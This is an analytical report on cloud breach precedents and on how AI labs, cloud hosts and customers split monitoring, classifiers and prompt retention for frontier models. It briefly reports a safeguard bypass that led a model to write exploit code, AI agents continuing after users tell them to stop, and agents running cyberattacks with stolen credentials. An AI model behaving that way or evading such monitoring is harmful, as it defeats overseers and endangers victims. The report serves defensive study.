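The settlement left open whether a host has any duty to the people whose data its customer stores. Other courts have reached different results in cases with different facts. Ontario's Court of Appeal refused to let a class action against Capital One and AWS go ahead, according to MLT Aikins' *Data breach and privacy claims*. In 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York let a negligence claim proceed against the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare over its handling of access keys. Thompson still owes $40.7 million in restitution, which a judge left in place when he resentenced her, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence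 for Capital One hacker*.

### Storm-0558 and the logs that cost extra

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents.

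When someone signs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that the person's software presents with each request. The service signs each token with a secret key to show that it is genuine, so anyone who has the key can make tokens in other people's names. Storm-0558 had a Microsoft key from 2016 that should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys after the manual process contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that had grown too old. Because of a separate flaw, the key also worked for organisations' mailboxes, so the group could access essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service.

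Microsoft controlled all of these safeguards, and customers could not have retired the key or fixed the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and it found that other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. It had bought a premium licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes, and its security team had written its own alert to flag unusual entries. The team saw anomalies on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. The first known access was on 15 May, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the attackers may have started earlier.

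Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logs. Buying them would not have been enough, since few organisations analysed this log in detail and the State Department's team drew on three years of experience with it. But without the log, a victim could not reconstruct the breach even after Microsoft reported it. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for victims it had identified, but could not produce records it had never collected. It first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken data on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June. The department asked for Microsoft's internal records to check for itself, but received only some of them.

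Notifications to victims were also slow and easy to miss. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. It told a British organisation on 19 June, three days after the State Department's report, and the Commerce Department on 23 June. It began notifying individuals around 4 July, and some mistook the messages for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought his looked fraudulent, changed his password without using the link, and learned from the FBI a month later that someone had been in his account. Legal restrictions initially kept Microsoft from giving government agencies the names of employees whose personal accounts the group had broken into.

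Microsoft also controlled most of the evidence about the cause. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the group had obtained the key. It soon realised it had no evidence for a central part of that account, but did not publish a correction until March 2024. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had stolen the key.

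The panel made recommendations but imposed no fines. It wrote that Microsoft had charged extra for detailed logging "until recently", and it urged the other cloud companies to drop such charges too. It wanted a minimum standard under which cloud companies would give customers, at no extra charge, a record of all access to their business data, including the companies' own access. They would keep these records for at least six months.

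### Snowflake and the optional second factor

Snowflake sells a cloud service for storing and analysing data. In the spring of 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copied the data and demanded money. Around 165 organisations received warnings that they might be affected, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024). Ticketmaster was among the companies investigating a possible breach.

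The criminals got the passwords from malware on machines that did not belong to Snowflake, SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reported. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found no sign of a breach in Snowflake's own systems. But the compromised accounts did not have multi-factor authentication turned on, according to teiss' *Cyberattacks on Snowflake customers more widespread than initially believed*. This setting requires users to supply something besides a password, such as a code from a phone.

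On a strict reading of the frameworks, the customers were at fault. They owned the passwords, some of which were several years old, and they had not used the second login factor that Snowflake offered. But forcing a second factor on everyone also causes trouble, because many logins come from automated programs that cannot answer a phone prompt. Customers need time to move those programs to another method.

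The case for making the second factor compulsory is better, at least for human users. Snowflake could have seen that many customers were making the same mistake and changed the rule for all of them at once, while each customer could see only its own weak accounts. Banks similarly do not let customers choose whether their cards have a PIN. Snowflake itself moved towards this view in June 2024, when it said that it was "developing a plan to require" a second factor, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*.

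The earliest known sign of the attackers dates from 14 April. Mandiant began to investigate five days later, after finding stolen data from a database it could not yet identify. By 14 May it had traced the thefts to several Snowflake customers, and the figure of 165 became public on 10 June. The customers bore the direct losses. The criminals extorted more than $2 million, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*.

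### Drift and the tokens between two providers

A breach in August 2025 began at the connection between two providers. Companies use Salesforce's cloud service to keep records about their customers. Another company, Salesloft, sells Drift, a chat tool that can connect to Salesforce. To connect the two, a company approves access tokens that let Drift work with its Salesforce records without a password each time. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that attackers stole such tokens and used them to take data from Salesforce customers.

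Three organisations had a part in protecting those records. Salesloft kept the tokens, the customer had approved the connection, and Salesforce accepted the tokens as valid. A customer with strong passwords and a second factor for every employee could still have lost its data, because the attackers did not need to sign in as an employee.

The extent of the damage was also hard to judge from one side of the connection. Salesloft published a notice about Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, and Google's first report, on 26 August, also concerned Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. This account comes from investigators rather than a court or regulator, so it is weaker evidence on responsibility than the record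 for Capital One or Storm-0558.

| Breach | Control that failed | Who owned it | Who raised the alarm | Time to discovery and notice | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital One, 2019** | Firewall settings and, arguably, AWS's defaults | Capital One; AWS for the defaults | An outside security professional | Nearly four months to the tip, then 12 days to the announcement | Capital One: $80 million fine and $190 million settlement |
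| **Storm-0558, 2023** | Retirement and protection of a signing key; checks on tokens | Microsoft | The State Department, a customer | At least a month to discovery; Microsoft began telling other victims three days after the State Department's report | No fine from the review panel; victims had to investigate |
| **Snowflake, 2024** | Passwords without a second factor | Customers; Snowflake for the default | Mandiant, an outside investigator | Five days to the first investigation, eight weeks to the public figure of 165 | Customers, through extortion |
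| **Drift, 2025** | Safekeeping of access tokens | Salesloft, which stored them | Salesloft published a notice; Google's investigators followed with a report | Six days from Salesloft's notice to Google's report, then two more to Google's wider warning | Not publicly settled |

In the first three cases, someone other than the owner of the failed control reported the failure. Assigning a control to one accountable party, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, makes it clear who must repair it. But the owner may be the last to learn that it has failed, so other parties need enough information to notice the failure and a quick way to report it.

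### Credentials, logs and defaults when the service is a model

Of the threats seen in past cloud breaches, credential theft applies most directly to AI models. Someone with a customer's cloud keys can call a model as easily as copy a database. The customer then gets the bill, as Thompson's victims did for her cryptocurrency mining.

Anthropic relies on a token from AWS to identify each caller on Claude Platform on AWS. An attacker who stole or forged such tokens could send Anthropic requests that appeared to come from a real customer. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends checking every token against a database of those actually issued, but it notes that outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity system cannot do this. A lab that uses its host's sign-in seems to be in that position. It could still ask for tokens that work only for a particular request or session, which the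 Board also recommends.

Claude Platform on AWS has a close counterpart to paid-for logs as well, because its audit log of inference calls is an optional extra. A customer that discovers a stolen key in June and only then turns on the log has no audit record of what happened in May, which leaves it in much the same position as the Commerce Department. Anthropic's console would still show basic details of each request, but not what the thief asked for.

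A free record of every call, kept for six months, would bring AI services closer to the standard the panel proposed for business data. The record could leave out prompts, so it could be compatible with zero data retention. It could show a key being used at odd hours or a sudden jump in traffic, but not whether a steady stream of requests was producing phishing emails.

The argument for compulsory defaults is stronger for call records than for full prompts. Anthropic only recommends that customers of the Google-managed service keep 30 days of logs, roughly as Snowflake left the second authentication factor optional, and careless customers will probably ignore the recommendation. Requiring call records would place little burden on those customers. Requiring them to store every prompt would create a new collection of confidential material that could be stolen, a risk that requiring a second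 factor does not create. In a host-operated service, the host also controls these defaults, so a lab that wanted a stricter one would have to persuade the host.

Warning customers is likely to be harder with AI models than it was for Microsoft, which had a direct relationship with its customers. If OpenAI learned of an attack on its model from another channel, it might not know that an insurer was using the model through Bedrock, so it would have to ask AWS to pass on the warning. If OpenAI wrote to the insurer directly, the message could easily look like the kind of email Congressman Bacon distrusted.

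### Attackers with their own accounts, and stolen weights

All four breaches had victims who held accounts at the affected service and had good reason to help. They could search their own logs, call the provider and complain about strange charges. When a customer misuses a model, nobody on the account will do any of this, and the logs that would identify the misuse belong to the customer, who has the most reason to delete them. The victims are outside the account. Someone who receives a phishing email, for example, usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which model or which cloud company served it.

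One episode in the Storm-0558 investigation is a closer parallel. The group ran part of its operation from a virtual server at a US hosting company. On 21 June 2023, after serving legal papers on the company, the US government obtained a copy of the server's disk, which gave investigators valuable information about the intrusion. A host can therefore help a great deal even when it hasn't noticed anything wrong. But the State Department had already found the intrusion and could tell investigators where to look, and the server had a disk to copy. Under zero data retention, a host might be able to hand over account details and usage figures, but no prompts or outputs.

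The precedents are also weak for the theft of weights. The signing key is the nearest match because it was one of Microsoft's most valuable secrets and Microsoft could not work out how it had lost it. The panel proposed logging all access to such keys and keeping the records for at least two years after a key expires, which could apply to weights with little change. But Microsoft both owned and guarded the key, whereas in a host-operated service the lab's weights are on the host's systems. Capital One, like such a lab, kept valuable data on another company's machines, but it controlled the settings that let Thompson in. A lab may have no such control over the systems on which its host runs the model.

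Recovering from a theft of model weights would also be different. Once Microsoft cancelled the key that Storm-0558 had stolen, the tokens the group had made with it stopped working, and the group's further attempts to use the key helped investigators identify its activity. A lab and its host could cancel every password and key involved in a theft of weights, but the thief would still have a working copy of the model.

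## What the lab, the host and the customer can each see of misuse

Finding misuse of an AI model, like finding the Storm-0558 intrusion, takes access to the traffic and a way to pick out the bad requests. The company that runs the service usually checks each request as it passes and later examines many requests together for patterns that no single one reveals. A lab whose model runs on a host-operated service therefore depends largely on the host to find the people misusing it.

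### Checking each request as it passes

Classifiers do the first check. To build the ones for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited uses, plainly harmless uses, and possibly legitimate uses close to weapons work, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It generated artificial prompts and answers of each kind, then trained language models on them to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through. These classifiers read prompts and outputs while the main model is working, and at first they covered only biological weapons.

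A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only material that does little harm.

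Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. In response, the US government placed export controls on the model for 18 days. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because several weaker models could do the same things, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

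What happens after a block depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Opus model answers instead and the app tells the user, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Through the API, the customer's software receives a refusal with a category, unless the developer has chosen to switch automatically to another model. Bedrock also returns a refusal with a category, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. AWS doesn't charge for a request blocked before the answer begins, but if the block comes later, it charges for the text already produced.

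The customer learns about every refusal and can usually trace it to a particular end user. An insurer that saw the model refuse 40 cybersecurity requests from one claims clerk in a week would have good reason to ask the clerk about them, but the lab may never learn of the refusals.

### Looking for patterns across requests

Some misuse looks harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who try hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only when a classifier can compare many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds people who coordinate several accounts or pass off threatening work as routine research. It also mentions AI agents that continue after a user tells them to stop, which can happen to a customer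 who has done nothing wrong.

Later analysis can be more accurate because the operator can use more time and computing power on each exchange when nobody is waiting for an answer. It comes too late to stop that exchange, but it shows how often the first check fails and supplies examples for improving it. Anthropic can have a language model generate many variations on a newly discovered attack, then train its classifiers to recognise them. It aims to do this within days or weeks.

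A lab that cannot see failures on a host's platform has fewer examples to learn from. It can partly make up for this by paying researchers who report ways around its safeguards and by hiring firms to monitor forums and black markets for such methods. Anthropic does both, and neither depends on where the model runs.

Comparing requests over time requires keeping them for a while, which conflicts with zero data retention. Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems meant to avoid this conflict by analysing stored traffic automatically, without letting their employees read it.

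Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes keeping the traffic in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of it for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. With OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

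Anthropic's design suits a bank whose access key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the people responsible. Restricting the programme to eligible customers lowers that risk. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the design also adds work for the customer's security team, which must now deal with the alerts.

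Anthropic plans to offer the same controls through all three large hosts, while OpenAI announced its system for customers of its own API. Anthropic's programme was due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers have zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, which on Bedrock lasts until 31 December. During this period, each request from some of the largest users of these models is checked, but there is little or no search for patterns across their requests.

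### Who runs the checks on each platform

In April 2026, AWS checked for misuse in the same way across most models on Bedrock. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS might run classifiers that labelled prompts and outputs with a type of harm and a level of confidence, and it used the results to look for recurring behaviour. It did not store the prompts or outputs, and no person reviewed them. AWS might also compile "anonymized classifier metrics" and share them with the labs.

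A lab could see from such metrics that flags for fraud had doubled in a month, which would help it decide what to work on. The metrics wouldn't show which customer was responsible or what the prompts looked like, so the lab couldn't check whether the same customer had also misused its own service.

The November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes different rules for different models. AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's models for automated analysis, except for several open-weight models. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS analyses all traffic, and its employees may review what the classifiers flag. If the first check misses an attack on an OpenAI model, AWS has nothing to analyse later. The November version no longer mentions anonymised metrics, so it is unclear whether AWS still shares them.

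AWS's documents conflict on whether Anthropic receives any Fable 5 traffic. Customers must turn on the "provider_data_share" setting to use Fable 5, but AWS states in its abuse-detection rules that it does not share retained prompts and outputs with labs. Anthropic also tells customers that the data stays in AWS. The setting's name is probably misleading, but a customer with strict confidentiality duties would want AWS to confirm that.

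Google Cloud normally logs prompts only after its classifiers detect something suspicious, and by default it exempts customers who have a master agreement with it. For Claude Fable and Mythos, it logs all prompts and responses and searches them with automated tools. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it also requires customers to let it share this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and says this is Anthropic's condition. Anthropic says in its guidance that retained data stays in Google's cloud, which could be consistent with sharing if Anthropic analyses the data there.

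Microsoft uses algorithms to look for recurring content or behaviour that suggests abuse of the OpenAI models it operates. It then has AI models review a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs, with human review where necessary. Some customers have permission to opt out of storage and human review. Microsoft may still review their traffic automatically as it passes, but it has no stored text to examine later.

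| Arrangement | Who checks each request | Who looks for patterns | What the lab can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, in flagged traffic | No prompts or outputs |
| OpenAI models sold by Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | No prompts or outputs |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS (inferred) | AWS, in all traffic | Probably no prompts or outputs |
| Other Claude models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, from classifier results | At most anonymised metrics |
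| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google, and apparently Anthropic | Prompts and responses, according to Google |
| Claude in a lab-operated service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Traffic that the customer's retention settings allow it to keep |

Detection of child sexual abuse images is a simple example of this division. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. It says its image detection covers its "first-party services". On Bedrock, AWS runs its own detection and may file its own reports.

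The strictest monitoring may not cover the models that attackers use most. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026. Every case involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Attackers may be avoiding the better-guarded models, which would suggest the safeguards work. But Anthropic's new retention rule doesn't cover the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, so AWS can search for patterns in the use of those models on Bedrock only through classifier results.

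### Whether the lab's classifiers work the same way on a host's platform

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described its real-time classifiers as "consistent across environments", including other companies' platforms. It said its later monitoring and its response to newly discovered attacks also covered every environment, but with "some technical implementation differences" that it did not list. Its policy at the time required it to document how a model would meet the same standard on a partner's platform, even if the partner used different safeguards.

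That statement is 18 months old and concerns classifiers that, at launch, covered only biological weapons. AWS provides some newer evidence for Fable 5, listing blocking classifiers for cybersecurity and biology among the model's features on Bedrock. Anthropic's system card lists two more areas: attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, and work that would speed up the development of rival frontier models. AWS's description doesn't mention these, so a Bedrock customer cannot tell from it whether classifiers for them run there too.

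Classifiers on Bedrock presumably run on AWS's machines, because AWS does not pass prompts to Anthropic. If so, AWS has to install every improvement to them. After the Amazon researchers' discovery, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to bring it back to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". A delay of a few days would be harmless while the model was unavailable, but would matter more if customers could keep using the model with the old classifier.

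Less is clear about OpenAI's models. AWS refers to "classifier-flagged traffic" but does not say who made the classifiers. Microsoft describes the filters as part of its own service, which is separate from OpenAI's, so any OpenAI classifier on Azure would have to be a copy that Microsoft runs. If OpenAI discovered a new kind of attack on its own service, it could protect Azure customers only by sending Microsoft an update or a warning.

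Even a lab that controls the whole system can be wrong about what its classifiers cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a gap in this coverage from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where outside contractors help Anthropic evaluate its models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged. About 50,000 people had access.

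Anthropic later had another of its models search the contractors' messages. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. Anthropic could check for misuse because it still had the transcripts. If the same mistake happened on Bedrock, AWS would have to notice it, and for many models AWS would have no stored text to search afterwards.

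### Filters that customers set for themselves

The hosts also offer filters that customers can adjust. With Bedrock Guardrails, a customer can define unwanted topics, set thresholds for harmful content, and detect or remove sensitive information, according to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*. Microsoft and Google also have adjustable content filters. The insurer could use such a filter to keep its claims assistant from giving medical advice or repeating a policyholder's bank details, which a host looking for serious misuse would have little reason to stop.

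These filters do not replace the host's own detection. A criminal customer can choose the weakest settings, and filtering one customer's content does not reveal that a second account is doing the same thing. A lab also couldn't rely on these filters when assessing the safety of its model, because each customer sets them differently.

When AWS suspects abuse, it relies on the customer's knowledge of its own end users. It sends the customer a small sample of prompt IDs and asks for an acknowledgement within 24 hours. It then expects the customer to investigate, look for a wider pattern and report the action it took. But Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a customer that never turned it on may have no records to check the IDs against.

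### A pattern split between three companies

A criminal group that spreads its work over several services can be hard to find even if every service has good classifiers. Suppose ordinary organisations buy models from three companies, and each company's classifiers raise an average of ten minor flags a month on each account for harmless reasons. The group opens an account with each company and produces 18 flags on each account. These numbers are invented, and the last row of the table assumes that harmless flags occur independently and at random.

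| | One company alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Flags expected from an ordinary organisation | 10 | 30 |
| Flags from the criminal group | 18 | 54 |
| Ordinary organisations, per 100,000, with at least as many flags | About 1,400 | About 5 |

A company that sees only its own 18 flags would have to investigate about 1,400 innocent customers to be sure of including the group. If the three companies combined their counts, the group would be on a list of about six customers.

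In practice, the combined list would be longer than six, because a security firm that tests its clients' systems will set off classifiers every month for legitimate reasons. The companies would also need to know that the three accounts belong together, which would be difficult if a group used a different shell company for each. Anonymised metrics wouldn't help, because they leave out the names, payment details and other identifiers that could connect the accounts.

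*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists requests spread across many false identities as one of the threats that arise once a model is in use. It also treats the developer, the company that serves the model and the user as separate possible adversaries, because any of them may defeat a safeguard the others rely on.

A lab can see more of the activity spread across services if it operates more of them itself. Anthropic runs Claude on its own platform, on Claude Platform on AWS and in Microsoft's Foundry, so it could in principle compare accounts across all three, subject to its customers' retention settings. It could not include accounts on Bedrock. Such comparisons would therefore be less likely to detect a group that divides its work between companies than one that divides it between the services Anthropic runs.

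### The work created by a small error rate

Flagging more suspicious requests helps only if someone can review them. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are misuse. Its classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless requests. This produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are misuse. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag and can do this for six hours a day, the service needs about 56 reviewers on duty every day.

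If an automated second check dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, about 580 flags would remain, which four reviewers could handle. But it would also dismiss nine real cases, so the service would miss 19 of the original 100.

Anthropic's large safety margin makes it even harder for people to check everything. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switch to another model. On a service with a million sessions a day, the rest could leave nearly 50,000 to review, most of them probably harmless. A threshold that works for blocking requests is therefore too low for deciding which ones a person should read.

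Microsoft employs these reviewers for the OpenAI models on Azure, AWS employs them for Fable on Bedrock, and the customer employs them under Anthropic's new programme. A bank's security team would immediately recognise its own authorised test of the bank's defences, while an AWS reviewer might spend an hour on it. An Anthropic specialist would be more likely to recognise a new way of getting past the model's safeguards. To do the others' part of the job, each would need information that the arrangement may prevent them from sharing.

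### Government and sovereign regions

Governments often require their data to stay in separate cloud regions and restrict where it goes and who may handle it. These rules tend to give the lab a smaller role in detecting misuse. For example, US government customers can use both labs' models through Bedrock, where AWS handles detection and the labs see little.

European rules have a similar effect. Microsoft keeps a separate store of abuse-monitoring data in each geography where it offers the models, and only employees in the European Economic Area review flagged content from models deployed there. On Bedrock, AWS stores retained traffic in the region that processed the request. These limits protect customers from foreign access, but an attacker who works through several regions may split the evidence, much as the criminal group did, unless the host can compare account details or flags across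 regions.

In classified government work, the model itself may also behave differently. In February 2026, Anthropic described its main Claude Gov model as a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had adjusted to refuse less often in classified settings. An intelligence analyst may have lawful reasons to ask about malware or weapons that an ordinary user would not have. In tests, the model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended. Anthropic saw little or no change in its measures of deception and sabotage.

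When a lab weakens a model's refusals for a government customer, controlling misuse depends more on classifiers and later review. A lab could supply classifiers for a closed network, but the operator would have to install the updates, and the lab would need permission to see the results. Lab employees with security clearances could do some of the review inside the network.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control model use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The conclusion is still plausible, because whoever controls the machines can turn off a classifier or change what it reports.

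A government could also do this by accident, as Anthropic did on its contractor platforms. Anthropic could review 133 million past exchanges to find what it had missed, but on a classified network it would need the government's permission to read any exchange.

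## Keeping and reviewing records of use

In 2026, labs, hosts and customers began to argue openly over the conflict between zero data retention and searching stored prompts for misuse. By December, most rules on storing prompts to the newest models were less than six months old.

### From no storage to 30 days

Until June 2026, AWS did not store Claude prompts or outputs on Bedrock, pass them to Anthropic or have employees read them. A bank's lawyers could approve Claude on Bedrock without asking who at Anthropic might see the bank's documents.

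On 9 June, Anthropic named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first covered models, its label for models capable enough to need extra rules. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires every prompt and output to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers a covered model. The data is then deleted automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. Customers with zero data retention could keep using earlier Claude models as before.

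At launch, AWS said Bedrock customers had to "opt into data sharing" before they could call Fable 5. This meant choosing a setting called `provider_data_share`. AWS offered no button for it in its console, so an administrator had to send a command and could not agree to the sharing by accident.

By July, AWS's documents described a different arrangement, in which AWS kept the data inside its own systems and its own employees did any human review. AWS's current rules, in *Data retention*, describe `provider_data_share` as a "legacy" setting that causes no sharing, despite its name. However, AWS says only that it does not share content with labs "today", so it is unclear whether any prompts reached Anthropic in the first weeks.

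Two details of the current rules are still unclear. AWS keeps Fable traffic for "up to" 30 days, while Anthropic requires at least 30, so AWS can satisfy both only by keeping all of it for exactly 30 days. The scope of human review is also unclear, because AWS's abuse-detection rules let its employees review traffic that classifiers have flagged, while its retention rules let them review any request. Review of only flagged traffic is more likely in practice because there is so much traffic, but a law firm would have to plan for the possibility that any request could be reviewed.

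### Bedrock's neutrality and Anthropic's reasons

Chris Farris, a cloud security specialist, objected that the sharing requirement destroyed Bedrock's neutrality. AWS had told customers that none of the competing labs on Bedrock would see their prompts. If a lab can demand the prompts in return for access to its best model, a business that chose Bedrock to keep its data with AWS loses much of the benefit. The business may compete with the lab or build its products on a rival's models.

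Moving review to AWS answers most of this objection, because prompts on Bedrock no longer go to Anthropic. But AWS employees may now read prompts that nobody read before, because Anthropic made human review a condition of access and AWS enforces it. AWS also consults Anthropic when deciding which customers to exempt.

Anthropic defended the 30-day rule by citing "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the preceding months, from ordinary fraud to cyberattacks in which AI agents did damage on their own. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers, and Anthropic says such cases are hard to spot without watching for abnormal traffic. Anthropic also wants to catch misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. It says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

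*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations and used an AI agent that delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. No single request would have revealed all of this. But the cases in that report all involved models outside the retention rule, so the example supports keeping records in general better than it supports keeping them only for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic justifies starting with those two by the harm a more capable model could do, which is a reasonable ground for acting early but not evidence that attackers were already using them.

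Thirty days is also a short time for an investigation, as the Storm-0558 case showed. If an attacker works slowly, a covered model's records of the early steps could be deleted before the attack ends.

### How Bedrock decides whether a request may run

Bedrock now has four retention modes. From strictest to most permissive, they are:

- `none`: AWS writes no prompts or outputs to lasting storage and shares none with the lab.
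- `default`: the model's own retention rule applies. AWS may keep data to detect abuse, but the lab does not receive it.
- `aws_review`: the customer also allows AWS employees to read what AWS keeps.
- `provider_data_share`: the old sharing permission, which AWS now treats in the same way as `aws_review`.

A customer can set a mode for a whole account or for one project within it. A fifth value, `inherit`, means the customer has made no choice at that level. For each request, AWS looks at the project, then the account, then the model's built-in default, and uses the first mode it finds other than `inherit`. AWS runs the request if that mode is at least as permissive as the minimum the model requires, and rejects it otherwise.

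Suppose the insurer sets its account to `none`. Its claims project inherits that setting, but its fraud-research project has its own setting, `aws_review`.

| Request | Mode that applies | Model's minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims project calls Fable 5.2 | `none`, from the account | `aws_review` | AWS rejects the request |
| Fraud project calls Fable 5.2 | `aws_review`, from the project | `aws_review` | The request runs; AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and may review it |
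| Fraud project calls Opus 4.8 | `aws_review`, from the project | `none` | The request runs; AWS stores nothing |

The mode sets the limit of what the customer permits, and the model determines what AWS does within that limit. In the last row, giving the fraud project a more permissive mode doesn't cause AWS to store its Opus traffic, because Opus 4.8 works with no retention.

The project setting lets the insurer confine human review to one team, which partly answers Securosis's complaint about an account-wide switch. But the project setting works only on `bedrock-mantle`, the newer of Bedrock's two entry points. If the fraud team called Fable through the other one, `bedrock-runtime`, AWS would apply the account's setting and reject the request. To use Fable there, the insurer would have to relax the setting for its whole account in that region. Settings also don't carry over between regions,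 so an administrator who has set `none` in Virginia would have to set it separately in Frankfurt.

Large organisations can prevent their teams from loosening the rules. AWS publishes one sample policy that forbids every mode except `none`, and another that permits storage but not human review. Both make Fable unavailable unless AWS has granted the account an exemption, which adds `none` to the modes the model accepts from that account.

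Developers can also confuse this setting with `store`. Under `default`, one of Bedrock's interfaces stores conversations so that the customer's software can retrieve them later. Setting `store` to false turns this off, but AWS may still keep a copy for safety review that the customer cannot retrieve. Someone at the insurer who changed only `store` could wrongly tell the compliance department that AWS kept nothing.

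### Google's rules, and whether Anthropic receives the data

Google has different rules for its own models and for other companies' most capable models, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Google can keep prompts to most of its own models for up to 90 days if it logs them after a classifier alert.

Google puts its own most capable models in a separate category, Google Frontier Models. The category includes Gemini 4 Neon, which has been generally available since 18 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google may log all prompts to these models and their responses, but it stores the logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days. Its automated systems turn the text into "anonymized shingles", presumably short overlapping fragments that software can compare. Customers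 with a master agreement, the negotiated contract that large organisations usually have, are exempt from human review.

Google uses the label "Advanced AI" for certain models from other labs: every version of Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. Customers must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project before using one of these models in it. The addendum instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and to review them with automated tools or, where necessary, authorised staff. An earlier version allowed storage for up to 60 days. Customers cannot encrypt these logs with their own keys.

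A large company with a master agreement can therefore use Gemini 4 Neon without Google's staff reading its prompts, but it has no such automatic exemption for Fable. The conditions labs set may explain part of the difference. Even so, Google's own models are easier for a regulated business to approve than the competitors' models Google also sells, which raises a question about neutrality much like the one Farris raised about Bedrock.

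Google's and Anthropic's documents still conflict on whether Anthropic receives Fable prompts from the Google-managed service. Google tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their prompts with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *API and data retention* says retained data is kept within Google's environment.

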